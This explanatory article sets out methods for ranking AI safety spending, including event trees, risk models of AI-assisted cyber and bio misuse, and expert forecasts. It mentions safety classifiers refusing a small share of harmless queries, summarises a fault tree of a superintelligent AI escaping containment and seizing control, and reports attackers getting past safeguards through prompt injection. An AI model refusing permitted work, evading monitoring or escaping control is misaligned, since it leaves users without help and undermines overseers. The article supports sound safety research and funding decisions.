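# Ranking AI Safety Investments by Cost-Effectiveness

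## What does it mean to rank AI safety investments by cost-effectiveness?

Ranking AI safety investments by cost-effectiveness means ordering the possible ways of reducing AI risks by how much harm each one avoids relative to its cost. These risks range from criminals using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack to developers losing control of their AI systems. Companies, governments and charitable foundations all fund this work, but none has the money, staff or computing power to do everything that might help.

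Ranking AI safety investments by cost-effectiveness combines two older practices. The first comes from engineers, who learned to break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale example. The second comes from economists who advise governments by weighing costs against benefits. Both practices have only recently been applied to AI. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act already calls on developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on what that is.

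### What counts as a safety investment

A safety investment is any use of money, compute (the processing capacity of AI chips), staff or time meant to lower the probability or severity of harm from AI. The economics paper *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses the term more narrowly to mean the number of data points that a model's provider, or a firm building on the model, collects for safety training. A ranking needs the broader definition because monitoring, outside research and delay are alternatives to spending the same resources on better training data.

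OpenAI's monitoring of its Astra model is an example from a developer. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have what it calls critical cyber capabilities. It had previously required monitoring only when it trained or evaluated models with tools, but it then extended the requirement to all of Astra's inference (the running of a trained model) with tools. When the monitoring system raises an alarm, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring is meant to give OpenAI a chance to stop a dangerous action before it does damage, and it uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

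The UK government funds research with a less direct benefit. Its AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to find ways of keeping AI systems reliable and under human control. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's page for *The Alignment Project*. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the fund had reached over £27 million by February 2026, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had supported 60 projects in eight countries. The institute hopes to gain knowledge that anyone who builds AI can use, even if no single grant prevents a particular incident.

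Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder in the field, paying for around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The $12 million figure comes from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. The foundation was also buying research, but it is freer to look for work that companies and governments neglect because it has no product to sell and no voters to answer to.

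### Expected harm, risk reduction and the ratio

Expected harm is how often a harmful event happens per year multiplied by the average harm when it does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the frequency into how often someone starts a dangerous sequence of events and the probability that the sequence then runs to its end. An event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of the sequence, is one way to work out that probability. Expected harm is the same for a loss of $500 million every year as for a loss of $50 billion once a century. Many people would not consider the two equal, and the paper recommends modelling extreme outcomes separately because its own method probably understates them.

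Risk reduction is the fall in expected harm, or in the probability of a stated catastrophe, that an investment causes. The word "causes" carries a good deal of weight. If a developer would have installed a safeguard anyway, a grant that pays for it reduces no risk at all. Residual risk is the expected harm left after the chosen investments are in place. The cost-effectiveness ratio is risk reduction divided by cost, so a higher ratio is better. (Health economists usually divide the other way round, and then lower is better.)

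Take an invented case, the misuse example. People misuse an AI system, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and four measures could lower it: safeguards, screening, response and monitoring. All the numbers in the example are made up. Suppose, just for the arithmetic, that some further measure costs $20 million a year and brings expected harm down to $900 million:

Risk reduction: $1,000 million − $900 million = $100 million a year  
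Cost-effectiveness ratio: $100 million ÷ $20 million = 5

Each dollar avoids five dollars of harm, but the remaining risk is still $900 million a year. A situation can therefore remain very dangerous even when the ratio is excellent.

Neither side of the ratio has to be measured in money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a period of very fast AI progress, lasting 18 months at full speed, in which a regulator can move compute from customers into safety research. Giving up 11.5% of the services customers would have had in that period cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, the same sacrifice cuts it to 14%. These results come from a scenario built on judgments about risk, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of the real probabilities. The sacrifice lowers the probability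 by 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second. Beyond this model too, people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about how cost-effective a given measure is.

### The next dollar and the average dollar

Most measures return less as spending on them grows. Suppose that doubling the $20 million above to $40 million reduces expected harm only a little further, to $870 million. The average ratio over the whole $40 million is 3.25, but the marginal ratio, the return on the second $20 million alone, is 1.5. If a different measure would return 2 on its first $20 million, the next $20 million should go to that measure first, even though 2 is well below the original measure's average of 3.25.

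Somebody deciding where the next dollar goes needs to know its marginal cost-effectiveness, but past results mostly show the average. Money already spent should not affect the decision. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for judging public spending proposals, tells officials to leave out costs that they have already incurred and cannot change. Even a programme with a good record may not be repeated. Applications to the Alignment Project are closed, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

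### Which option comes first, and whether any is worth it

Cost-effectiveness analysis ranks options using a common unit of benefit, such as deaths avoided or percentage-point reductions in the probability of catastrophe. It can show which measure avoids the most deaths per million dollars, but not whether that measure is worth the million. Cost-benefit analysis can also show whether a measure is worth its cost, because it puts harm and cost in the same unit, usually money. In the misuse example, harm is already in dollars, so the ratio can be used for both purposes. The second $20 million has a ratio of 1.5, so it ranks below the rival measure, which has a ratio of 2. But both avoid more harm than they cost, so a funder with enough money should buy both.

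The UK government's manual recommends cost-benefit analysis for comparing shortlisted options in detail, and reserves cost-effectiveness analysis for proposals whose benefits officials cannot express in money. Its standard example is defence, where officials can add up a programme's costs but cannot easily price the peace it helps to keep. Much of AI safety looks similar, and the manual classes both cyber security and public safety as matters of national security. It also describes ranking options by their summary figures as only a first step, because officials must still consider uncertainty, the effect on public budgets, who gains and loses, and any effects they could not price.

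These conventions are policy choices, and governments revise them. In the United States, the corresponding guidance for regulations is Circular A-4. The White House budget office issued a new version in 2023, then rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025).

To include deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a population is willing to pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. People quote a round figure of about $10 million for US policy, but this is now somewhat low, at least for transport. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance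 on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) started from $9.1 million for 2012, and the department's adjustments for prices and incomes have raised the figure to $14.2 million for 2025.

The name is easily misunderstood. The UK government, which uses the term "value of a prevented fatality", says that the figure is "not the value of a life" but the value of a small change in risk, and that leaving it out would in effect value safety at zero. The figure is an average over a representative sample, and the manual rules out using it for emergencies and rescues. Extending it from road safety to the death of a large part of humanity is a much bigger step, because what people would pay for a slightly safer junction tells us little about the value of preventing such a catastrophe.

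If every option prevents only deaths, the value chosen for a statistical life cannot change their order, but it can change which options are worth their cost. A measure that costs $35 million and prevents three expected deaths is not worth its cost at $10 million a death, but it is at $14.2 million. When one option prevents deaths and another prevents financial fraud, the value chosen can change their order as well. Cost-benefit analysis can also be used to assess the size of the whole budget. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites the economist Charles Jones's estimate that spending at least 1% of GDP a year against catastrophic AI risk is worthwhile.

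### What a safety investment costs

Money is the most visible resource an AI safety investment uses, but often not the main one. Staff time can be scarcer, because few people have the right skills. Experts with a rare combination of knowledge worked part-time for up to a month to estimate the numbers for just one of Murray and colleagues' risk models. Even gathering evidence for a ranking therefore takes time from people who might otherwise be building safeguards.

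Compute costs can change quickly. The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen users' requests to Claude models and the models' answers, raised compute costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor adds only about 1% and is more robust. On compute alone, the safeguard's cost-effectiveness improved more than twentyfold, so anyone still using the old figure would rank it far too low. Percentages like these are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's 20% figure for safety monitoring applies to the compute it monitors. As The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute that is, so outsiders cannot convert the figure into dollars.

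Delay counts against a safety investment because useful systems arrive later. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was slowing development while it added safeguards, it gave no start or end date (TechSpot, 2026), so the losses from that decision are also hard to estimate. In the model that Gan uses, customers wait longer both for better models and for the compute that becomes available when capability research (work on making models more powerful) finishes. Slower progress reduces risk by giving safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also increases risk by prolonging people's exposure to a dangerous system at the current level.

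The last kind of cost is forgone benefits. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, leaving those users without help. With the later system, the rate over a month of traffic was 0.05%, which *Exstill* (2026) lists alongside other published costs of safeguards. Economists treat all such losses as opportunity costs, meaning the value of the best alternative use of the resources a measure takes up. This helps avoid counting the same loss twice. When compute moves from customers to safety research, the cost can be measured as the services those customers lose or as the market price of the compute, but not as the sum of the two.

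### Why capability thresholds do not give a ranking

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to particular protections once a model reaches a named level of capability in areas such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. These frameworks should not be read as lists of priorities, because a capability is, in the words of Murray and colleagues, "only the source of risk". How much harm follows depends on who wants to misuse the model, whom they attack and how good the defences are. Jackson and colleagues add that capability tests cannot establish whether a company's proposed protections are in proportion to the threat.

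The thresholds also leave out cost. OpenAI's decision that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities triggered the extra monitoring. This kind of trigger involves no comparison with what the same compute could have achieved elsewhere, such as in safety research. Restating the thresholds in terms of harm would not fix this. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and California's law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risk by events that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Both standards are closer to real harm than a hacking test is, but neither helps to choose between two ways of reducing it.

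Still, the companies have a reason for working this way. They can test a model's capabilities before release, whereas data on harm that AI has caused is scarce, and a company may have to act before anyone has built a credible risk model. A threshold is a reasonable way to decide when protection is due, but choosing the protection is a separate task. Murray and colleagues propose using risk models, among other uses, to find the steps in an attack where scarce defensive resources would do the most good. So far they have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks.

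### How to rank, who is protected and who pays

How to rank the options is partly a technical question about where the probabilities come from and how to use a number that could be wrong by a factor of ten. It also depends on who is protected and who pays. A total doesn't show who is protected, because $100 million of avoided harm counts the same whether it would have fallen lightly on a whole country or ruined one town. Much of the harm from AI is an externality, meaning it falls on people other than the decision-maker. A company that would bear less than a fifth of the harm therefore loses money by paying for a measure whose total benefits are five times its cost.

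## How does an event tree turn a danger into a number?

An event tree breaks a danger into steps whose probabilities people can estimate one at a time. It starts from one initiating event, such as a burst cooling pipe in a nuclear reactor, and branches at each later step that can succeed or fail. The reactor's tree branches on whether the emergency pumps start and whether the containment building holds. Every branch has a probability, and every path ends in an outcome, from a safe shutdown to a release of radiation.

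A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted outcome, such as a damaged reactor core, back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. Engineers often combine the two methods, using a fault tree to estimate how likely the pumps are to fail and an event tree to follow what happens if they do.

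The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied both methods to American nuclear power plants. There had been too few meltdowns to estimate their frequency directly, but the engineers knew something about how often parts such as valves and pumps failed. The trees let them estimate the probability of a rare disaster from failures that were common enough to observe. People who study AI risk hope to do the same, although they have much poorer data on how often the individual failures occur.

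### The misuse example as an event tree

In the misuse example, where all the numbers are invented, criminals attempt a serious attack 10 times a year with the help of an AI system. The model's safeguards fail to stop them 20% of the time. An attacker who gets past the safeguards completes the remaining steps 5% of the time. Screening outside the AI company, such as by a bank or a laboratory supplier, then fails to stop the attack 50% of the time. A successful attack does $20 billion of harm.

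The probability of reaching the end of a path is the product of the probabilities along it:

| How an attempt ends | Probability | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards stop it | 0.8 | 8 |
| The safeguards fail, but the attacker cannot complete the remaining steps | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 1.9 |
| The attacker completes the steps, but screening stops the attack | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.05 |
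| The attack succeeds | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.05 |

The four probabilities add up to 1, because every attempt must end in one of these ways. Only the last does harm:

Successful attacks: 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 a year  
Expected harm: 0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion a year

An average of 0.05 attacks a year means one every 20 years. Most years would bring no loss, and a few would bring $20 billion. The loss averages $1 billion a year, but no actual year would bring that amount.

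The multiplication is correct only if each probability describes the cases that reach that step. The 50% for screening must be the share it misses among attackers who have already beaten the safeguards and finished their preparations, and who are probably more skilled than most. If screening misses only 30% of attackers in general, using that figure in the tree would wrongly lower the estimate from $1 billion a year to $600 million.

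Expected harm is the product of five estimates (the number of attempts, the three probabilities and the harm), so their errors multiply too. If the true value of each were double its estimate, expected harm would be $32 billion.

For an OR gate, it is easiest to start from the probability that none of the causes occurs. If the causes are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − p) for short

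Suppose attackers can get past the safeguards by disguising a request, which works 15% of the time, or by using a stolen copy of the model, which works 6% of the time. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.85 × 0.94, or about the 20% in the tree. Adding the two probabilities gives 21%, because it double-counts the cases in which both would work. The error grows with more causes. Ten causes with a probability of 15% each would add up to 150%, whereas the formula gives 80%.

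The same formula converts the yearly average into the chance of at least one successful attack. With 10 attempts a year that each succeed 0.5% of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, in one year and 63% over 20 years.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) was an early attempt to apply these methods to advanced AI. Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree for a scenario in which an AI far more intelligent than people seizes control and causes a global catastrophe. Writing before large language models, they concentrated on a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself. In their tree, the catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold: superintelligence is possible by this route, someone builds the seed AI, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not make its own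 goals safe, and nothing deters it.

Barrett and Baum then added five risk-reduction measures to the tree: setting up review boards for risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others. Arrows connect each measure to the failures it could affect. Encouraging safety research has 30 arrows because its effect could differ from one failure to the next. It might easily persuade developers to attempt a safety proof before launch, but do little about a flaw in the theory that appears once the AI is already improving itself. Ranking the measures requires this detail because a measure's value depends on where in the tree it acts.

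The tree could not produce a ranking, however, because Barrett and Baum gave it no probabilities. They considered many of the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. In some places they did not know which gate to draw and wrote "AND/OR?" instead.

Because of that uncertainty, people can agree on every failure rate and still disagree about how much a measure is worth. Suppose that safety work before launch and safety work during self-improvement each fail 30% of the time, independently. If either is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, or 9% of the time. If both are necessary, the goals are unsafe when either fails, or 51% of the time. Reducing one failure rate from 30% to 20% lowers the probability of unsafe goals by 3 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second.

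### SaferAI's six steps

By December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, had a method for putting numbers on such pathways. The method of Murray and colleagues has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm that a success does.
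3. Estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help.
4. Choose measurable indicators of AI capability, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and records the harm that results.

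Linking the factors to test scores should save work later. When a more capable model appears, researchers can look up its scores instead of consulting the experts again.

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what hackers do. Where an attacker has alternative techniques, the paper distinguishes between an OR gate, which lets the attacker try them all, and a "choice" gate, which allows only one.

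One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Without AI, the attackers get into the network 60% of the time. They then run their code 50% of the time, gain higher privileges 70%, spread through the network 65% and deploy the ransomware 80%. About 30% of victims pay. Only this last probability is below 50%, yet the product of all six is about 3.3%, and any further steps in the model can only lower it. A defender who halved the chance of any one step succeeding would halve that figure.

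### What the cyber models found

The estimated risk was higher with AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The risk from amateur email fraud increased most, mainly because AI can research victims and write personal messages to them. The estimates were higher still for an AI able to solve every task in the two hacking tests the researchers used. These higher estimates are probably now the better guide, since the October 2025 systems are more than a year old.

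The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware aimed at large companies, but this is weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers. Language models playing security experts estimated the effect of AI in eight of the nine risk models, including these two. Their explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower than those for a world without AI, and Murray and colleagues found that this alone lowered the averages.

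The main cause of the increase varied by scenario. AI made attacks more likely to succeed in some, brought in more attackers in others, and sometimes increased the damage. The fourth factor, the number of attempts per attacker, was never the main cause. So no single point in the tree is the best place for funders to intervene against every kind of attack.

Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on the factors in the ransomware model for smaller companies, which let the researchers compare their estimates with the language models'. On the probabilities of individual steps, the two groups differed by less than 6% on average. On quantities such as the number of attackers, the language models' estimates were up to 70% lower. Once all the factors were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language models' estimate. Language models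 are attractive because human estimates take so much work. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider the results more useful for setting priorities. This advice is sensible, but even the comparisons between scenarios depend largely on language models' answers.

The cyber models also leave out the probability that safeguards fail, so they can't be used to estimate what a better safeguard is worth. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI, on the grounds that determined people can still get around safeguards. In the misuse example, the same assumption would raise the safeguards' failure rate from 20% to 100%, and expected harm from $1 billion to $5 billion a year. Murray and colleagues suggest that, as safeguards improve, modelers multiply by the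 probability that an attacker gets past them.

### Bayesian networks

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different approach, using Bayesian networks, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables linked by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. When analysts learn the value of one variable, they can use the rules of probability to update all the others, including working backwards from an observed attack to its likely causes.

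The misuse example can show how this works. Suppose that the AI is either weak or strong at hacking, and that developers initially put the chance of a strong one at 20%. Attackers complete the remaining steps 2% of the time with a weak AI and 17% with a strong one, which averages out at the 5% in the tree. The developers then run a test that strong AIs pass 90% of the time and weak ones 20%, and the AI passes. The probability that it is strong rises to:

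(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 53%

The chance that attackers complete the steps rises from 5% to almost 10%, and expected harm roughly doubles to $2 billion a year. With an ordinary event tree, someone would have to notice the test result and decide how to update the tree.

Jackson and colleagues sketched a network for phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into revealing information or opening malicious files. Its variables include how well the AI writes and how good the company's email filters are, and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They also collected evidence that could supply the probabilities. In one experiment, 54% of recipients clicked links in messages from an automated AI campaign, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. But they found no standard method for turning such results into probabilities for a network, and their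 own network is an illustration with no risk estimate.

The contrast with SaferAI is smaller than it looks. SaferAI also stores its models as Bayesian networks, but in a simple form that can calculate little beyond the overall probability of a successful attack. The Berkeley researchers object that Monte Carlo simulation usually needs established historical data, but SaferAI runs it on expert estimates.

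The bigger difference is that SaferAI estimates the dollars of harm per year from a particular kind of attack, whereas the Berkeley group wants the probability that AI has crossed a line at which a company or regulator should act. SaferAI's output is closer to what a ranking needs. The Berkeley design makes it easier to include defences and update the numbers, but it can become unmanageable, since a variable that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

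### When safeguards fail together

AI developers often use several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Take two that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a new way of disguising requests, defeats both of them 5% of the time. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, so in the other 95% of cases each must fail with some smaller probability q:

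0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053  
Both fail: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%

Someone who tested each safeguard separately would measure a 10% failure rate whether or not the failures shared a cause. They couldn't tell from the results that both safeguards fail together five times as often as expected.

The shared cause also changes what is worth buying. If all failures are independent, a third safeguard of the same quality reduces the joint failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. If the shared cause defeats the third safeguard as well, the rate falls only from 5.3% to 5.0%. Removing the shared cause instead would reduce the rate for the original two safeguards to about 0.3%.

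The steps of an attack can be linked in a similar way. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues note that an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Suppose that each of these steps succeeds 10% of the time with a weak AI and 50% with a strong one, and that the AI is equally likely to be either. Each step then succeeds 30% of the time on average, and multiplying these averages gives a 9% chance that both succeed. The correct figure is 13%, the average of 1% for the weak AI and 25% for the strong one.

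SaferAI deals with part of the problem. Its experts estimate each step assuming that the attacker has completed the previous one and that the AI has a particular test score. Each simulation run also takes all its values from a single expert, so one person's high estimates stay together. But the models treat every step as either a success or a failure. They leave out cases like the burglar who gets in but sets off an alarm, which makes every later step harder.

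Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Including it can take much more work, because each pair of uncertain numbers may need its own estimate, and five numbers form 10 pairs while ten form 45. The workshop participants saw this as a practical reason to keep models small. When the purpose is to choose between safeguards, the links between those safeguards seem most worth estimating.

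### What critics doubt

The September 2026 workshop report contains most of the serious objections to these methods. Its lead authors include developers of both the SaferAI and the Berkeley approaches, so they know the weaknesses well but also have a stake in how those objections are answered.

The most serious objection is that nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, because people use it for almost anything and its developers cannot fully explain how it works. Engineers can make such a list for the parts of a nuclear plant. Barrett and Baum added boxes marked "other" throughout their tree to make it logically complete, but it is hard to see how anyone could put a well-founded number in such a box.

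Touzet and colleagues respond that safety should not depend on probabilities alone. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five also impose fixed requirements for unacceptable events. They concede that current AI systems are too opaque to support such strong guarantees, so for now their answer is largely an argument for more research.

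A model may omit even pathways that experts can imagine, because nobody has time to include them all. Many of the workshop participants' concerns imply that current estimates may be lower bounds on the total risk. The report suggests that lower bounds can be good enough for setting priorities, but not for showing that a system is safe.

That is true only if the missing pathways would not change the order. Suppose the misuse example leaves out other kinds of attack that do a further $1 billion of harm a year. A narrow measure prevents 40% of the harm in the tree and none of the rest, so it avoids $400 million. A broad measure prevents 25% of both, so it avoids $500 million. Only $250 million of that is in the tree, so the broad measure ranks second. Incomplete models are therefore biased against measures that protect against many things at once.

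Event trees also don't capture how attackers and defenders respond to each other over time. In the misuse example, cutting the safeguards' failure rate from 20% to 10% should halve expected harm, but if attackers react by trying twice as often, it returns to $1 billion. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their cyber models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Standard Bayesian networks cannot directly represent this feedback either, because their arrows cannot form loops. Researchers could simulate both sides or update their models often, but the workshop participants worried that the field lacked the resources to keep up.

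All of this matters more because people cannot check estimates for catastrophes against events, and even for rarer disasters the evidence arrives slowly. If the misuse example were exactly right, the chance of no successful attack in ten years would be 61%, compared with 37% if the true risk were twice as high. Ten years without an attack would therefore do little to show which estimate was better.

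Predictions about common crimes are easier to check. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicted that AI would increase damage tenfold and yearly losses barely changed, researchers would know to review the model. The Berkeley group proposes testing whether a network supplied with earlier data would have predicted later incidents. But the records are poor even for common crimes. Loss estimates vary widely between sources, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part.

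Without better data, the modellers rely on indirect checks such as sensitivity analysis, which varies one number at a time to show where a mistake would matter most. In the misuse example, if the chance of completing the remaining steps could be anywhere from 1% to 25%, expected harm would range from $200 million to $5 billion a year. If the chance that screening fails could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, expected harm would range only from $800 million to $1.2 billion a year. Better evidence about the attackers' abilities would therefore be more useful than better evidence about screening.

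Researchers can also compare several models. The workshop report reasonably points out that two models may give different estimates of the total damage but the same ranking of measures by how much they reduce it, and a funder choosing between measures mainly needs the ranking. Matching rankings are reassuring only if the models are fairly independent, because models that rely on the same experts, hacking tests or language models can share the same mistake, just as two safeguards can share a weakness.

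The most direct evidence comes from testing one branch at a time. In randomised trials, researchers can give some novice hackers access to an AI model and measure how much better they do on a challenge than those without it. They can then compare the difference with the number in the tree. This works for amateurs using today's AI, but nobody can run a realistic trial with a leading state's spies or with an AI that does not yet exist.

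## How is the risk reduction from a safeguard estimated?

Nobody can directly observe how much a safeguard reduces risk, because that depends on the harm that would have happened without it. In the misuse example, cutting the safeguards' failure rate from 20% to 10% would avoid $500 million a year. That figure is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to find out whether the new failure rate is 10% and whether the attackers who now fail would otherwise have done any harm.

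Researchers can estimate different parts of the event tree using experiments, records of past incidents and expert judgement. Experiments can measure how often a safeguard fails and how much AI helps an amateur. Records can show how often criminals attempt common kinds of attack. Experts have to estimate the rest, which is most of the tree for the worst catastrophes.

### Testing the safeguard itself

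Developers test safeguards by having people attack them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the results in an update for policymakers. Developers' own figures showed a slight fall in the success rate of prompt injection, which means giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

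The chance of getting past a safeguard depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try has the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance of getting past a safeguard within ten tries implies about a 7% chance on a single try and a 97% chance within 50. The event tree requires the figure for real criminals, who might give up after two refusals or keep going for months, and these tests don't measure how persistent criminals are.

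Bengio and colleagues report important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. One reason is that developers release new models so quickly that researchers struggle to evaluate the safeguards under realistic conditions.

### What AI adds to an attack

Even a precise failure rate only measures how often requests get past the safeguard, and a blocked attacker may carry on without AI. The misuse example leaves this out. The improved safeguards stop one more attempt a year, which would have had a 5% chance of completing the remaining steps. If the same attacker would have a 1% chance without AI, blocking the request lowers the chance from 5% to 1%, and the improvement avoids $400 million a year instead of $500 million. If the chance without AI were 4%, the improvement would avoid only $100 million.

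Researchers measure this difference in human uplift trials, which compare people who have access to AI with people who don't. In 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the internet-only group. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports these results alongside surveys of forecasters from before and after the trial.

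Those percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial also could not rule out that AI doubled the success rate. A larger trial would be worth paying for if its result could change which measure a funder chooses.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect on work that people can do at a computer. Novices answered difficult biology questions and solved design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken without AI, the novices with AI outscored the experts.

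This study was also small, with 57 participants, who all knew whether they had AI. It may understate what AI can contribute, because the models often did better alone than the novices did using them. As people learn to use AI well, the measured uplift could grow even if the models stayed the same.

The two results are compatible because a novice can get much better at answering questions about laboratory work without getting any better at doing it. If most amateurs fail at the practical work, a safeguard that withholds the answers prevents less harm than the fourfold figure suggests. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already urged analysts to study every step of an attack, including access to materials and facilities, instead of concentrating on the information models provide.

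Both trials used models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about what today's models add. Nearly 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This suggests that those safeguards prevented little of whatever harm novices could do with the models.

### What incident records leave out

Companies can count the requests their safeguards block, but they cannot see what would have happened otherwise. In the misuse example, the safeguards block eight attempts a year. If those attempts had gone ahead, 5% of the attackers would have completed the remaining steps, and screening would then have stopped half of those. The safeguards therefore prevent 8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.2 successful attacks a year. A company that reported all eight blocked attempts as prevented attacks would overstate the reduction by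 a factor of 40.

For rare catastrophes, there may be no relevant incidents to count. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a finding that terrorist attacks using biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. The average epidemic in another historical dataset killed about 300,000. The epidemic average gives some idea of how bad an epidemic caused by a terrorist would be, but the death toll from past attacks is almost no help in estimating how likely one is. Neither figure shows how much a safeguard would reduce the risk.

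### Asking experts about AI and epidemics

Where records are lacking, researchers ask people for estimates. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered experts in the relevant field the most valid source, but scarce. They suggested people who have forecast well in the past as a partial substitute, although some doubted that forecasting skill would carry over to such technical subjects.

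*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, is the largest study of how AI might help people use biological weapons. Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

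The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. The 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented people from getting around their models' safeguards and companies that make DNA to order were legally required to screen their customers and orders.

To compare these protections with other investments, a funder could convert the forecast into deaths and money:

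Fall in annual risk: 1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points  
Expected deaths avoided: 0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 a year  
Value at $10 million a life: $8.5 billion a year

The question covers epidemics with a minimum of 100,000 deaths, so the true figure would be higher. But the calculation holds only if AI has already given half of non-experts this ability. If the chance of that were 20%, the scenario would contribute 170 expected deaths avoided, worth $1.7 billion.

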